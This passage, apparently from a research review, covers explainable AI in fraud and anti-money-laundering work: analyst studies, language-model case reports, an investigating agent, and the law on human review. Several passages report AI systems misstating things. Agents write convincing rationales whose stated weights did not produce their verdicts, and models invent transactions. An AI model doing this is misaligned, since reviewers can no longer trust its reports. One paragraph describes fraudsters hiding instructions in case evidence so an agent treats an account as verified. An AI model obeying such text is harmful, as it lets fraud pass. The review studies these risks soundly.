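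If anything, the money-laundering investigators worried about trusting the model too much. One had never looked closely at the scores but said of the priority label, "This influences me quite a bit." Another thought the label might help some colleagues but could also bias their judgement. A coordinator feared that investigators would waste time wondering why an alert had scored so high. Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that investigators risk putting little effort into low-scoring alerts and more into high-scoring ones.

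That could be a problem or a sensible use of time, depending on how often the labels are right. The interviews are not enough to tell which, because they do not show how long investigators spent on each kind of alert or what they missed.

Gerlings and Constantiou suggest either hiding the score from investigators or explaining it in terms they use, such as where a customer lives and usually shops. Coordinators objected to losing the score because they used it to decide which alerts to hand out first, but a bank could show it only to them. Explaining the score is less certain to reduce bias than hiding it, since explanations at the retailer made analysts more confident but no more accurate.

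The interviews also suggest that people may want an explanation without distrusting the model. When the model closed alerts by itself, its developers were responsible for the result and the investigators had little need to understand it. When investigators saw a score and made the decision themselves, they were responsible and wanted to know what the score meant. Coordinators wanted reasons partly because auditors might ask for them.

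Cirqueira and colleagues offer a more detailed list of what fraud experts need. They grouped 13 tasks involved in reviewing a case into seven requirements:

- how confident the model is, and where it tends to fail
- similar and dissimilar past cases
- a display that the expert can explore and change
- relationships between details, within a case and across cases
- which details matter most to the model overall
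- the model's reasoning as rules in plain language
- how each detail affected this particular decision

A feature attribution mainly meets the last of these. Three fraud experts at a bank assessed the resulting design principles in interviews, but they had not used a screen based on them.

*The Role of Explainable AI in Fraud Detection of Insurance Claims* (van den Berg, Gerlings and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with five experts at four Dutch organisations, including a chief analytics officer and a head of anti-fraud, but no one whose main job was to investigate claims. The analytics officer found it fairly easy to build a model and harder to train people to use it. The head of anti-fraud worried about investigators with decades of experience who keep digging until they find something suspicious, and hoped that data would correct this bias. Investigators at the bank, by contrast,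 feared that a score would bias them.

### Police and security analysts

In the studies of banks and insurers, researchers mostly had to rely on people's own accounts of how they used a model. For *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) instead tracked the eye movements and mouse clicks of six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency. These analysts work out which sexual offences the same person may have committed. For a given offence, an AI tool listed the 20 likeliest matches with a probability for each, and used colour to show how much each of five features had contributed. The analysts could also open a table that compared the offenders' behaviour without AI.

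The analysts opened this table at least ten times in 12 of the 16 sessions. On the main screen, they looked most often at the case number, which they needed to look up an offence in other databases. Woodhams and colleagues interpret this as partial trust, meaning that the analysts used the predictions selectively and checked them against other evidence. But comparing behaviour was already part of the job, so the analysts might have opened the table just as often if they had trusted the tool completely. How often they opened it also varied greatly. One analyst opened it 38 times in the first session and 18 in the second, while another opened it four times and then once.

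The analysts found the tool easy to use but disagreed about whether it was useful. Their ratings rose from session to session although the tool stayed the same, which supports the suspicion that familiarity also raised the ratings at the retailer. The study did not address whether the checking made the links more accurate.

The police analysts noticed when a chart in the tool displayed incorrect data by mistake. Experts at the insurer Achmea, by contrast, had accepted conflicting explanations. One likely reason for the difference is that police analysts can check a chart against the case records, whereas nothing in an insurance file shows which features a model used.

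Security analysts, who review alerts about possible attacks on computer networks, have made requests similar to those of the retailer's analysts. Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, showed ten people from one security team an alert from a hand-written rule and an alert from a neural network, the latter with and without LIME and SHAP explanations. One participant said the explanations showed details "I never would have thought of checking", and expected to work faster by starting with the most important ones. But the participants as a group saw no advantage in analysis time for either kind of alert.

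The participants asked for examples, for earlier analyses of the same type of alert, and for the past performance of the rule or model behind it. Many also wanted to know more about how the model worked in general. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had planned to hide such details from analysts. But the participants discussed only prepared alerts for a single type of attack, so it is unclear how much of this information they would read during a shift.

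*ContextBuddy* (2025), another security study, measured both trust and accuracy. Participants, some of whom were not security analysts, classified alerts with different versions of a support tool. Accuracy was 65.4% with the version that had the highest average trust rating, 5.23, and 86.5% with a version rated 4.95. The difference in trust is small compared with the spread of individual ratings, so participants may have trusted the two versions about equally. Even if they did, the trust ratings did not reflect the 21-point difference in accuracy.

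### Which reasons for trust have researchers tested?

Six possible influences on trust recur in these studies. Researchers have tested few of them, and hardly ever with fraud analysts.

| Factor | Who named it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with prior knowledge | The retailer's analysts | Partly tested: placebo lists lowered ratings |
| Ease of checking | The retailer's analysts | Observed among police analysts, but not varied |
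| Variety of explanations | Jesus and colleagues, not the analysts | Not tested |
| Track record | The retailer's analysts, security staff | Similar past cases tested on a simulated analyst only |
| Feedback on outcomes | The retailer's analysts, insurance managers | Not tested with fraud analysts |
| Workload | The retailer's analysts | Not tested |

Trusting an explanation because it agrees with prior knowledge is risky. An analyst who believes only reasons that fit past experience will reject nonsense, but may also dismiss a correct warning about a new kind of fraud. An explanation that repeats what the analyst already thinks can raise confidence without adding information.

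The model's track record would give analysts a better reason to trust or distrust a score, provided that it covers payments like the one they are reviewing. Accuracy across all payments would make the model look far more reliable than it is inside the review band. For many kinds of payment, though, there may be too few cases with known outcomes to establish a record.

Feedback would let analysts build such a record in memory. The retailer's analysts normally receive periodic feedback on their overall performance and on specific payments they got wrong, and they missed it during the experiment.

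Analysts want a single window mainly because of their workload. According to *Aiding Humans in Financial Fraud Decision Making*, investigators have to piece together alerts, transaction histories, social media and legal rules by hand, and current displays add another layer of information. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on security alerts, cites similar complaints about explanations that do not fit into analysts' existing tools.

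Ekhart (2022), in *Taking down malicious webshops*, designed an interface for the Dutch police's internet-fraud reporting centre that gathers the signs for and against a suspicious online shop, so that analysts don't have to search for them. Three analysts tried it, and Ekhart reports that the design allowed fast and accurate decisions. Three analysts are too few to show how much of this was due to the layout.

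*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes a design that could separate some of these influences. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 alerts, four with each of four explanation styles, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers recorded accuracy, time, mental workload and trust. A fraud department could use the same design and also vary queue length, because analysts under pressure might stop reading explanations or rely more on the score.

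## Case reports written by AI systems

Many of the analysts in those interviews wanted to search less and see everything important in one place. Newer software is meant to provide this using a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots. Simpler tools use the model to turn a score and its feature attribution into a few sentences. More ambitious ones use an agent (a language model that can call other programs) to look up records, write a case report and recommend a decision.

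### From a score to a paragraph

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses the simpler version to find money mules, customers whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe the steps:

1. A tree-based model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week on 280 features, such as how the last seven days' transactions compare with the last 180.
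2. Cases above a cut-off of 0.8 become alerts. The analysts can investigate about 100 a week.
3. TreeSHAP calculates each feature's contribution, and the system keeps the ten largest, whether they raised or lowered the score.
4. A language model receives the score and, for each of the ten features, its meaning, the customer's value, typical values and the SHAP value. The instructions ask for red flags that explain the score, in plain language, with no speculation beyond the data.
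5. An analyst reads the result, investigates and decides whether the customer is a mule. The decision later becomes training data for the model.

One of the published texts mentions a recent surge in activity and five open accounts, and adds that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)", which could point to the misuse of "established accounts". The 32 years are very probably the customer's age, because age in days is the model's most influential feature overall and the text goes on to say that the latest account was opened recently. If so, the language model mistook the age of a fairly young adult for the age of an account and presented it as a reason for suspicion. The analyst confirmed the alert anyway, perhaps for good reasons found elsewhere.

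The instructions also make the text one-sided. The ten features can include some that lowered the score, but the required format has no field for signs of innocence, only for red flags, reasons and evidence.

The bank's three analysts liked the texts. They had found an earlier version with SHAP charts slow to interpret, and said the texts helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible. Zhang and colleagues did not time the analysts or compare their decisions with and without the texts.

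They do report that analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts, against 61% under the old rules, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. That is roughly 269 confirmed mules a month instead of 129. Most of this gain presumably comes from the better model, since the old rules produced different alerts. The 89% also depends partly on the analysts' judgment, which they formed after reading a text that lists reasons for suspicion. If the text persuaded them to confirm a doubtful case wrongly, the confirmation rate would rise and the case would enter the training data as a confirmed mule.

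### An agent that reaches its own verdict

In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) tested an agent that, unlike OCBC's language model, recommends a decision. The data were 6,362,620 transactions from PaySim, a simulator of mobile-money payments, and 8,213 of them (0.13%) were fraudulent. A tree-based classifier scored the transactions. Sharma first removed the senders' balances from its inputs, because a quirk of the simulator made fraud almost trivially easy to recognise from those balances.

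The agent ran on the language model Llama 3.3 70B and investigated only payments with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, the equivalent of a review band. It had four sources of evidence:

- the details of the transaction
- the classifier's score, with the five largest SHAP contributions
- the links between the two accounts and other accounts
- the payment's distance from the most similar known frauds and known legitimate payments

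It then had to return "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", with written reasons.

In one case of fraud, someone moved 411,566.70 into an account that had been empty and had received money from nine different senders. The score was 0.677, and the two largest contributions to it pointed towards fraud. In its report, the agent called the score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious. But its verdict was "not fraud", because the nearest legitimate example was closer (0.014) than the nearest fraudulent one (0.072).

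Sharma ran the agent on 60 cases, half of them fraudulent. Treating every case with a classifier score of at least 0.5 as fraud gave 43 correct decisions (71.7%), while the agent made 39 (65.0%). The agent disagreed with the classifier in eight cases, each time changing "fraud" to "not fraud" because of a nearby legitimate example. This correctly cleared two genuine customers but let six frauds through. The agent never chose to escalate a case.

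The study gives no sign that the agent improved on the classifier, but eight cases are too few to show that it was worse. If each departure from the classifier had been equally likely to help or to harm, a split at least as uneven as two to six would still occur about 29% of the time. Llama 3.3 is also far behind current models, which might use the same evidence better.

The even mix of fraudulent and legitimate cases affects this result too. The agent newly missed 6 of 30 frauds and newly cleared 2 of 30 legitimate payments. At the online retailer's 15% fraud rate, the same behaviour would mean 3 more missed frauds and almost 6 fewer wrongly declined payments per 100, so accuracy would rise. The retailer would still lose money, because a missed fraud costs it 3.75 times as much as a wrong decline.

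The agent could see links between accounts, which this version of the classifier did not use. Sharma suggests that the agent had little chance to outperform the classifier because all its tools drew on the same classifier and features, but this is not quite right. In the case above, the nine senders were new information that supported the correct conclusion, and the agent noted them but gave them too little weight.

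### Trusting the verdict and trusting the reasons

The agent wrote a coherent rationale each time it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Sharma concludes that these rationales were "a source of misplaced confidence" rather than evidence of better judgement. No analyst read the reports, so the study did not measure anyone's confidence. The study does show that a reader could not have used coherence to tell the two good departures from the six bad ones.

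Sharma therefore wants researchers to separate reliance on an output from reliance on its justification. Suppose an agent recommends approving the headphones payment because it resembles an earlier legitimate order. One analyst might approve it because the agent has usually been right about such payments, and researchers can use the agent's past verdicts to judge whether that is sensible. Another might approve it because the resemblance sounds convincing. Past verdicts are not enough to judge whether that is sensible, because the agent may argue just as well when it is wrong. Researchers would have to check whether convincing reasons accompany right verdicts more often than wrong ones.

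Sharma also tried a rule that sent a case to a person if the agent contradicted a classifier score of at least 0.65 or at most 0.35, and otherwise accepted the agent's verdict. The rule caught two of the agent's errors. Even if a human reviewer had decided both cases correctly, 41 of the 60 verdicts would have been correct, fewer than the 43 from ignoring the agent.

### Is the report true, and to what?

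A report can describe the evidence correctly but give the wrong explanation for the model's score. For example, it might correctly say that the headphones buyer's account is two hours old and that the addresses differ, when the score rested mainly on the type of phone. Even a report that is right about both the evidence and the model may leave the analyst's decision unchanged or make it worse.

Checking a report against the evidence is the easiest of these tests, because an analyst can compare each statement with the records. In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) had language models draft suspicious activity reports, which American banks send to the authorities when they suspect a crime. The drafts were reasonable for simple cases. In complicated ones, the models invented interactions and transactions even when told not to add anything, and checking the drafts cancelled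 out the time saved.

Their remedy was to split the work between several agents, including one that compares the draft with the data. Keeping the checker separate seems to matter. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of agents that investigate computer-security alerts, found that having an agent review its work within the same line of reasoning made its verdicts less accurate overall. The paper proposes a design in which a separate component challenges the first conclusion and an ordinary program, without a language model, retrieves the records.

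Fraudsters can also tamper with the evidence, since they write some of it. For example, a delivery note or a message to customer service could contain an instruction telling the AI agent to treat the account as verified. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) cites a public competition in which all 13 leading models tested were vulnerable to hidden instructions. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and a fraudster can try many times.

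An analyst can't check a report against the model's computation by reading the case file. At OCBC, evaluators rated texts by three language models on 20 alerts, without knowing which model had written each text. The model the bank chose scored 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.90 for completeness. The most common errors across all three models included exaggerating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten. All 20 alerts involved confirmed mules, so the test did not cover texts about innocent customers.

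People also make such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues write that low transaction activity lowers SHAP values, and infer that inactive accounts are a stronger sign of a mule. But negative values in their chart mean lower risk, so they should have inferred the opposite.

A case report written by an agent has to explain the agent's own decision as well as the model's score. Sharma's agent described the score as its strongest evidence but decided against it, so the weights it stated cannot be the ones that produced the verdict. Gabani cites research in which language models' accounts of their own decisions differed sharply from feature attributions, and other work in which editing the intermediate reasoning did not always change the answer. A bank could test an agent's explanations by changing one fact in a case and checking whether the verdict and the reasons change to match.

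### Do people decide better with a written explanation?

No published trial appears to have compared professional fraud analysts' accuracy, time and reliance when deciding alerts with and without a written AI explanation. Gabani reviewed 18 sources, up to May 2026, on language models in fraud detection and investigation. Only three had any evidence from human evaluation or users, and Gabani lists controlled results for reviewers among the remaining gaps.

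The trial closest to a test of AI-written case reports took place in the anti-money-laundering department of a bank in Georgia. For the master's thesis *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Bagashvili (2025) had 52 employees do four tasks: summarise a contract in Slovak, summarise a company document in Russian, search for bad press about a company, and check the background of someone who wanted an account. Half the group used a chatbot for two of the tasks, and the other half used it for the other two.

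| Average per task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 28.5 min | 13.8 min |
| Accuracy | 78.3% | 83.9% |
| Corrections needed | 1.23 | 0.71 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.20 | 4.23 |

The time saving is large enough to be convincing. The accuracy gain is less certain (p = 0.012), because the test treats two results from the same person as independent. The abstract also describes five tasks and two separate groups, which conflicts with the rest of the thesis. More importantly, the employees were finding and summarising information, not deciding whether an alert was a crime, and half the tasks involved a foreign language. Bagashvili also did not measure how often they accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot.

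Those who spent longer with the AI tended to be more accurate (time and accuracy had a correlation of 0.44, against 0.16 without the AI). Perhaps they checked more, although some tasks may have taken longer and also been easier to get right.

Naik and colleagues had six experienced investigators assess their drafts, but this evidence is weaker than it may look. The paper reports a 61% time saving, although nobody timed the work. That figure is an average efficiency rating of 3.06 out of 5, converted into a percentage. By the same conversion, a draft with the lowest possible rating would count as saving 20%.

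The best evidence on reliance comes from lay people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online to predict either incomes or school results. Some saw only an AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive prose. The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. But people followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03), and the increase was about as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, or larger.

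Feedback did not make the explanations useful here, even though participants learned the right answer after every decision. The results that Berger and colleagues pooled had suggested that such feedback might help. Extremely persuasive texts also slowed people down, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared on the screen. Including the time the text took to appear would make every explanation look slower.

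*From Text to Trust* (2025) tested language-model analyses on predictions of income and reoffending, and found no significant change in accuracy or in over-reliance.

AI-written explanations seem to sway experts too, though the evidence comes from another field. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, studied people screening proposals for health innovations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that 72 experts and 156 other screeners judged 48 proposals with no AI, with a bare recommendation, or with a recommendation and its reasons. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press account of the newer version of the study, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not, although screeners followed the latter more often.

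By contrast, one experiment found that an AI's written explanations clearly helped people. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. They got 48.5% right when they saw only its answer and 72.5% when they saw its written explanation. With the explanation, they accepted more of its correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and answered correctly more often when it was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%).

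The kind of task probably explains much of this difference. Everything needed to solve a law-school question is on the page, so a reader can find a flaw in the explanation by checking each step. Careful reading can't reveal whether a stranger will pass mathematics, or whether the headphones are a birthday present. Fraud review is in between, because an analyst can check "the addresses differ" in seconds but can't check "this pattern suggests a mule" without more investigation.

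Explanations that point to something checkable may therefore be more useful than fluent ones. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, watched 23 experienced quiz players work with AI teammates. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players drop wrong answers 12% more often. But the features that made players trust an explanation, such as quotations, differed from those that predicted it was right. Coherent reasoning was one sign that an explanation was right, unlike in Sharma's eight cases. The facts in a quiz explanation can be obviously wrong, whereas Sharma's agent reported true facts and weighed them badly.

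### What a written report could save

These reports are easier to justify when the work is mainly gathering records and writing them up. Naik and colleagues cite an official American estimate that the final stages of a suspicious activity report take between 25 and 315 minutes. OCBC's system writes its text in about six seconds. If an analyst has to consult five systems before forming a view, a program that collects the records saves time even if its assessment is not useful.

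AI-written reports are much less likely to save time in quick reviews. The OCBC text about the 32-year-old is about 120 words long and takes about half a minute to read. The retailer's analysts spent 38 seconds on a whole payment when they had the score. In a mule investigation, a paragraph like that could save more time than it takes to read, but it could nearly double the time spent on a card payment.

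Agents are also consistent. Sharma's agent consulted the same four sources in the same order in all 60 cases and stored every result. The stored results do not prevent errors, but a supervisor can use them to find exactly where an investigation went wrong, as Sharma did with the distances to past cases. Notes typed by a hurried analyst rarely allow that, and a bank may have to keep records in any case.

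Shorter investigations should reduce backlogs, but the most dramatic figures come only from vendors. Sayari's *Alert Adjudication AMLA Intelligence Brief* (2026), a marketing document about money-laundering alerts, claims that the company's product resolves 70% of false alarms automatically and cuts the time per case from about 20 hours to under two minutes. The document also estimates that up to 9,500 false alarms a day waste 1,733,750 hours a year, but that is half an hour per alarm, which does not fit the 20-hour figure. Sayari gives no rate of wrongly closed alerts alongside these figures, so a smaller backlog could mean that more crime goes unexamined.

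Sharma sees the agent's most defensible role as collecting and organising evidence, with separate rules governing the decision. A bank could go further and hide the agent's verdict until the analyst has made a first judgement. That would preserve an independent opinion, but analysts may then stick to a wrong first judgement. The quiz players always answered before seeing suggestions from two AI teammates. When their first answer was wrong and one teammate agreed with it, they rejected the other's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

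## What law and supervisors require of human review

The law gives banks much freedom to decide whether an analyst checks a score, and even more to decide what the analyst sees. The European Union's AI Act largely exempts fraud detection, but EU data-protection law may require human review, depending on how the decision affects the customer. American, British and Singaporean rules focus more on how long a bank may take and who bears the loss than on the reviewer.

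### Why the AI Act mostly leaves fraud models alone

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. Point 5(b), reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, covers systems that judge people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. The score for the headphones payment would fall outside point 5(b) even without the exemption, because it does not estimate whether the buyer can repay a debt. The exemption matters for software that screens loan and card applications, where the same documents can be used to detect forgery and to assess credit risk.

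Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is exempt from point 5(b) only if fraud detection is its main purpose. The exemption then applies even if a credit assessment later uses the system's output. Anti-money-laundering systems don't qualify for the exemption, but they are high-risk under this point only if they are linked to a credit assessment and meant to serve it. A European bank could therefore run a model like OCBC's, which looks for money mules, without these duties. A tool that looked for mules and also set overdraft limits might be high-risk.

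The high-risk classification depends on what a system is for, so a bank cannot avoid it just by adding an analyst. The bank also cannot avoid it by splitting the system into parts that look harmless, because the Commission would treat linked programs, including AI agents, as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

The guidelines are not binding, and *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the date for a final version. They don't resolve a mismatch within the act. Recital 58, part of the act's explanatory preamble, refers only to fraud-detection systems "provided for by Union law", according to *AI Act Documents*, but point 5(b) has no such condition. A recital can't override the article it explains, but a customer could still use it to argue for a narrower exemption.

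The Commission counts bank accounts and payment services as essential services when it interprets the credit-scoring rule. Because of the exemption, however, someone whose bank freezes their account because of a fraud score can lose access to both without the protections a loan applicant would get.

### Automation bias as a legal term

Where a system is high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the act's rule on human oversight, requires a design that lets people oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

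- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system.

No bank has to comply with this yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for Annex III systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

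Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 makes the provider, the company that develops the system, responsible for awareness of automation bias, although the bank controls some causes of the bias, including workload, tiredness and training. Article 26(2) requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. They think the bank's duty should include it, at least for the causes within the bank's control.

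They also expect some providers to only display a warning, which they think would not be enough because the article requires effective oversight. A provider could also go too far and design a screen that encourages reviewers to doubt every output. The extra mistakes would then harm the bank and the customers it wrongly blocked.

Enforcement will be difficult because a single decision rarely reveals automation bias. Calling a decision biased also requires knowing the right answer, and fraud departments often don't know it for payments they declined. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could examine the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. This might expose an analyst who cleared 40 alerts in a minute. In less extreme cases, speed is little evidence of inattention, since the retailer's analysts in the second experiment worked faster with the score and turned away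 fewer genuine customers.

Technical standards could eventually define effective oversight more precisely. But according to European Parliament Research, only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

### When the score is itself the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies and has no general exemption for fraud models. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

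The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman identified as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

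The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender drew "strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

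Suppose a bank's model recommends freezing 100 accounts and an analyst agrees 95 times. This resembles the SCHUFA case because the recommendation nearly always determines the result, and a frozen account can stop someone from paying the rent. If the model's output counts as the decision, the analyst's later review doesn't make it a human one.

But here the bank controls both the model and the final decision, so the customer at least knows whom to ask, and the gap that worried the judges is smaller. The German court also assumed, in the question it referred, that lenders relied strongly on the score, so the judges did not examine how carefully anyone at the lender had considered OQ's application. Applying the ruling to a bank's own analyst therefore extends it.

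Guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 offer another test. A decision counts as solely automated unless someone with the authority and competence to change it reviews it in a meaningful way. A 95% agreement rate doesn't show whether a review meets this test. Suppose that 95 of 100 recommendations were right. A careful analyst who overruled four of the five wrong ones, and one right one by mistake, would agree 95 times. An analyst who overruled five at random would also agree 95 times, but would catch a wrong one only about once in every four batches of 100. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to know which recommendations each analyst rejected and what each had looked at.

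The type of decision matters as well. The assessments in this table are inferences from the judgment and the guidelines, not settled law.

| Decision | Human part | Effect on the customer | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's system declines the headphones order | None | Usually small, since another card may work | Probably not |
| A bank's system freezes a current account | None | Large | Probably |
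| An analyst decides on a payment in the review band | Substantial | Varies | Probably not |
| An analyst approves nearly every recommended freeze within seconds | Doubtful | Large | Arguably |

Unlike SCHUFA's score, a score in the review band does not point to one answer. The question of whether the system's decision is "solely automated" arises more clearly in the first two rows, where no analyst takes part.

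A score from an outside vendor may be closer to the SCHUFA case, particularly if the vendor pools data from many banks, decides how to use the data and keeps its method secret. If the vendor only runs the model on the bank's instructions, the bank remains responsible for the decision under the GDPR.

Article 22 of the GDPR allows an automated freeze only if it is necessary for a contract, the customer has explicitly agreed to it, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Recital 71 gives fraud monitoring as an example of what a law may authorise, but a bank relying on that ground still has to find a law that does so. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must let the customer obtain human intervention, comment and contest the decision.

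The human reviewer can come in after the freeze. An analyst who handles the complaint with only the same score and six reasons may repeat the original mistake. A phone call to the customer or proof of address would give the second review information the first lacked.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 in a separate data protection package. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, found that a compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop the change.

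### American guidance asks more about the model than the analyst

American supervisors replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the OCC and one other agency. The OCC announced it to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

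The new guidance is mainly for banks with assets over $30 billion. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

For a fraud model that matters to the business, good practice under the guidance includes:

1. Checking the design, assumptions and data, generally before first use.
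2. Comparing the model's output with what actually happened.
3. Monitoring whether it still works as customers, products and conditions change.
4. Having independent experts, with enough influence to bring about changes, challenge it.

The second step is hard in fraud detection because outcomes are missing for declined payments. A comparison limited to approved payments would omit those that the model scored as riskiest and the analyst found most suspicious.

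Banks are expected to validate the models they buy too, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. Explanations have only a small role in the guidance. It mentions measures of interpretability, alongside comparison with other models, as one way for the people who validate a model to examine its design. A bank could therefore satisfy the guidance without showing SHAP values to its analysts.

The 2011 guidance advised banks to examine why people overrode a model and to track how those overrides turned out, since frequent or successful overrides could mean that the model needed revision. The monitoring section of the new guidance has no equivalent passage. A bank still needs these records to know whether its analysts improve on the score, but the new guidance gives it less reason to keep them.

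The guidance currently covers the scores that a bank's AI agents read, but it excludes simple rules, such as a fixed limit on payment size. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, including the agents that interpret those scores and the programs that write case reports. Banks are left to apply their own controls to these excluded systems. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a summary by the consultancy CRA, says the agencies plan to request information about them.

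Banks have firmer duties once a customer disputes a payment. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers such as debit-card purchases, gives an American bank ten business days to investigate. The bank may take up to 45 days if it provisionally refunds the customer, and up to 90 for some transfers, including those from new accounts. If it finds no error, it must explain its findings in writing and tell the customer that they have the right to request the documents it relied on.

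In a lawsuit over an allegedly unauthorised transfer, the bank must also prove that the customer authorised it. A low fraud score would be weak proof, because it shows only that the payment resembled legitimate ones. A record of the device, the login and a call to the customer would be more useful. These rules do little to help victims of authorised scams, who made the transfer themselves.

### Britain and Singapore set deadlines

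Britain's Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 let a bank delay a suspicious transfer until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order, so that it can contact the customer. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer by the end of the first business day after receiving the order. It may hold the payment only for as long as it needs to make its inquiries.

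The regulations neither require an analyst to form the suspicion nor set a minimum score for it. A suspicion can be reasonable even if fraud is less likely than not, but a bank that relied on a score of 560 would have to know how often payments with that score turn out to be fraudulent. The analyst has to put the grounds for the delay into words, and an explanation could help with this, though the experiments did not measure that benefit.

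Under Britain's mandatory reimbursement scheme, the victim's bank has five business days to repay an eligible claim. It can pause this period to gather information, but must decide within 35 business days. It can refuse if it proves the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable to the scam.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework sets out who bears the losses from certain phishing scams, in which a customer enters login details on a fake website. It took effect in December 2024, and a duty to monitor for fraud in real time began six months later. If more than half the money leaves an account of at least S$50,000 within 24 hours, the bank must either block further suspicious transfers until it reaches the customer, or notify the customer and hold the transfers for at least 24 hours. A bank that fails in its duties bears the whole loss.

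The framework does not cover scams in which the customer chooses to pay. For those, the Protection from Scams Act 2025 lets the police order banks to restrict the account of a likely victim who refuses to believe the warnings. This gives a bank analyst another option when a customer insists that a romance or an investment is real.

| Action | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Britain: hold a suspicious payment | Until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order |
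| Britain: repay a scam victim | 5 business days, or up to 35 with pauses |
| Singapore: hold transfers that rapidly drain a large account | At least 24 hours, or until the customer confirms |
| Singapore: restrict a likely victim's account by police order | 30 days, renewable |
| United States: investigate a disputed electronic transfer | 10 business days, or 45 to 90 days with a provisional refund |

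These limits leave time for a phone call and even for the slowest reviews described earlier. When the bank can hold a payment for days, a few seconds spent reading an explanation will hardly matter.

Supervisors in Britain and Singapore deal with AI mainly through general duties. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, such as firms' duty to seek good outcomes for consumers. The Prudential Regulation Authority, in its model risk principles for larger banks, treats a model that is hard to explain as more complex. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that cover human oversight and explainability, with stricter controls where AI poses more risk.

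British privacy law comes closer to addressing the analyst who nearly always agrees with the model. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with rules that allow most automated decisions, provided that customers can comment on them, contest them and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision came from profiling. Profiling is the automated evaluation of a person, which would include a personal fraud score.

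### What a bank may tell the customer

EU payment law requires a bank that refuses a payment order to tell the customer and, if possible, give the reasons and explain how to correct any factual errors, unless other law forbids this. British rules on delayed payments are similar.

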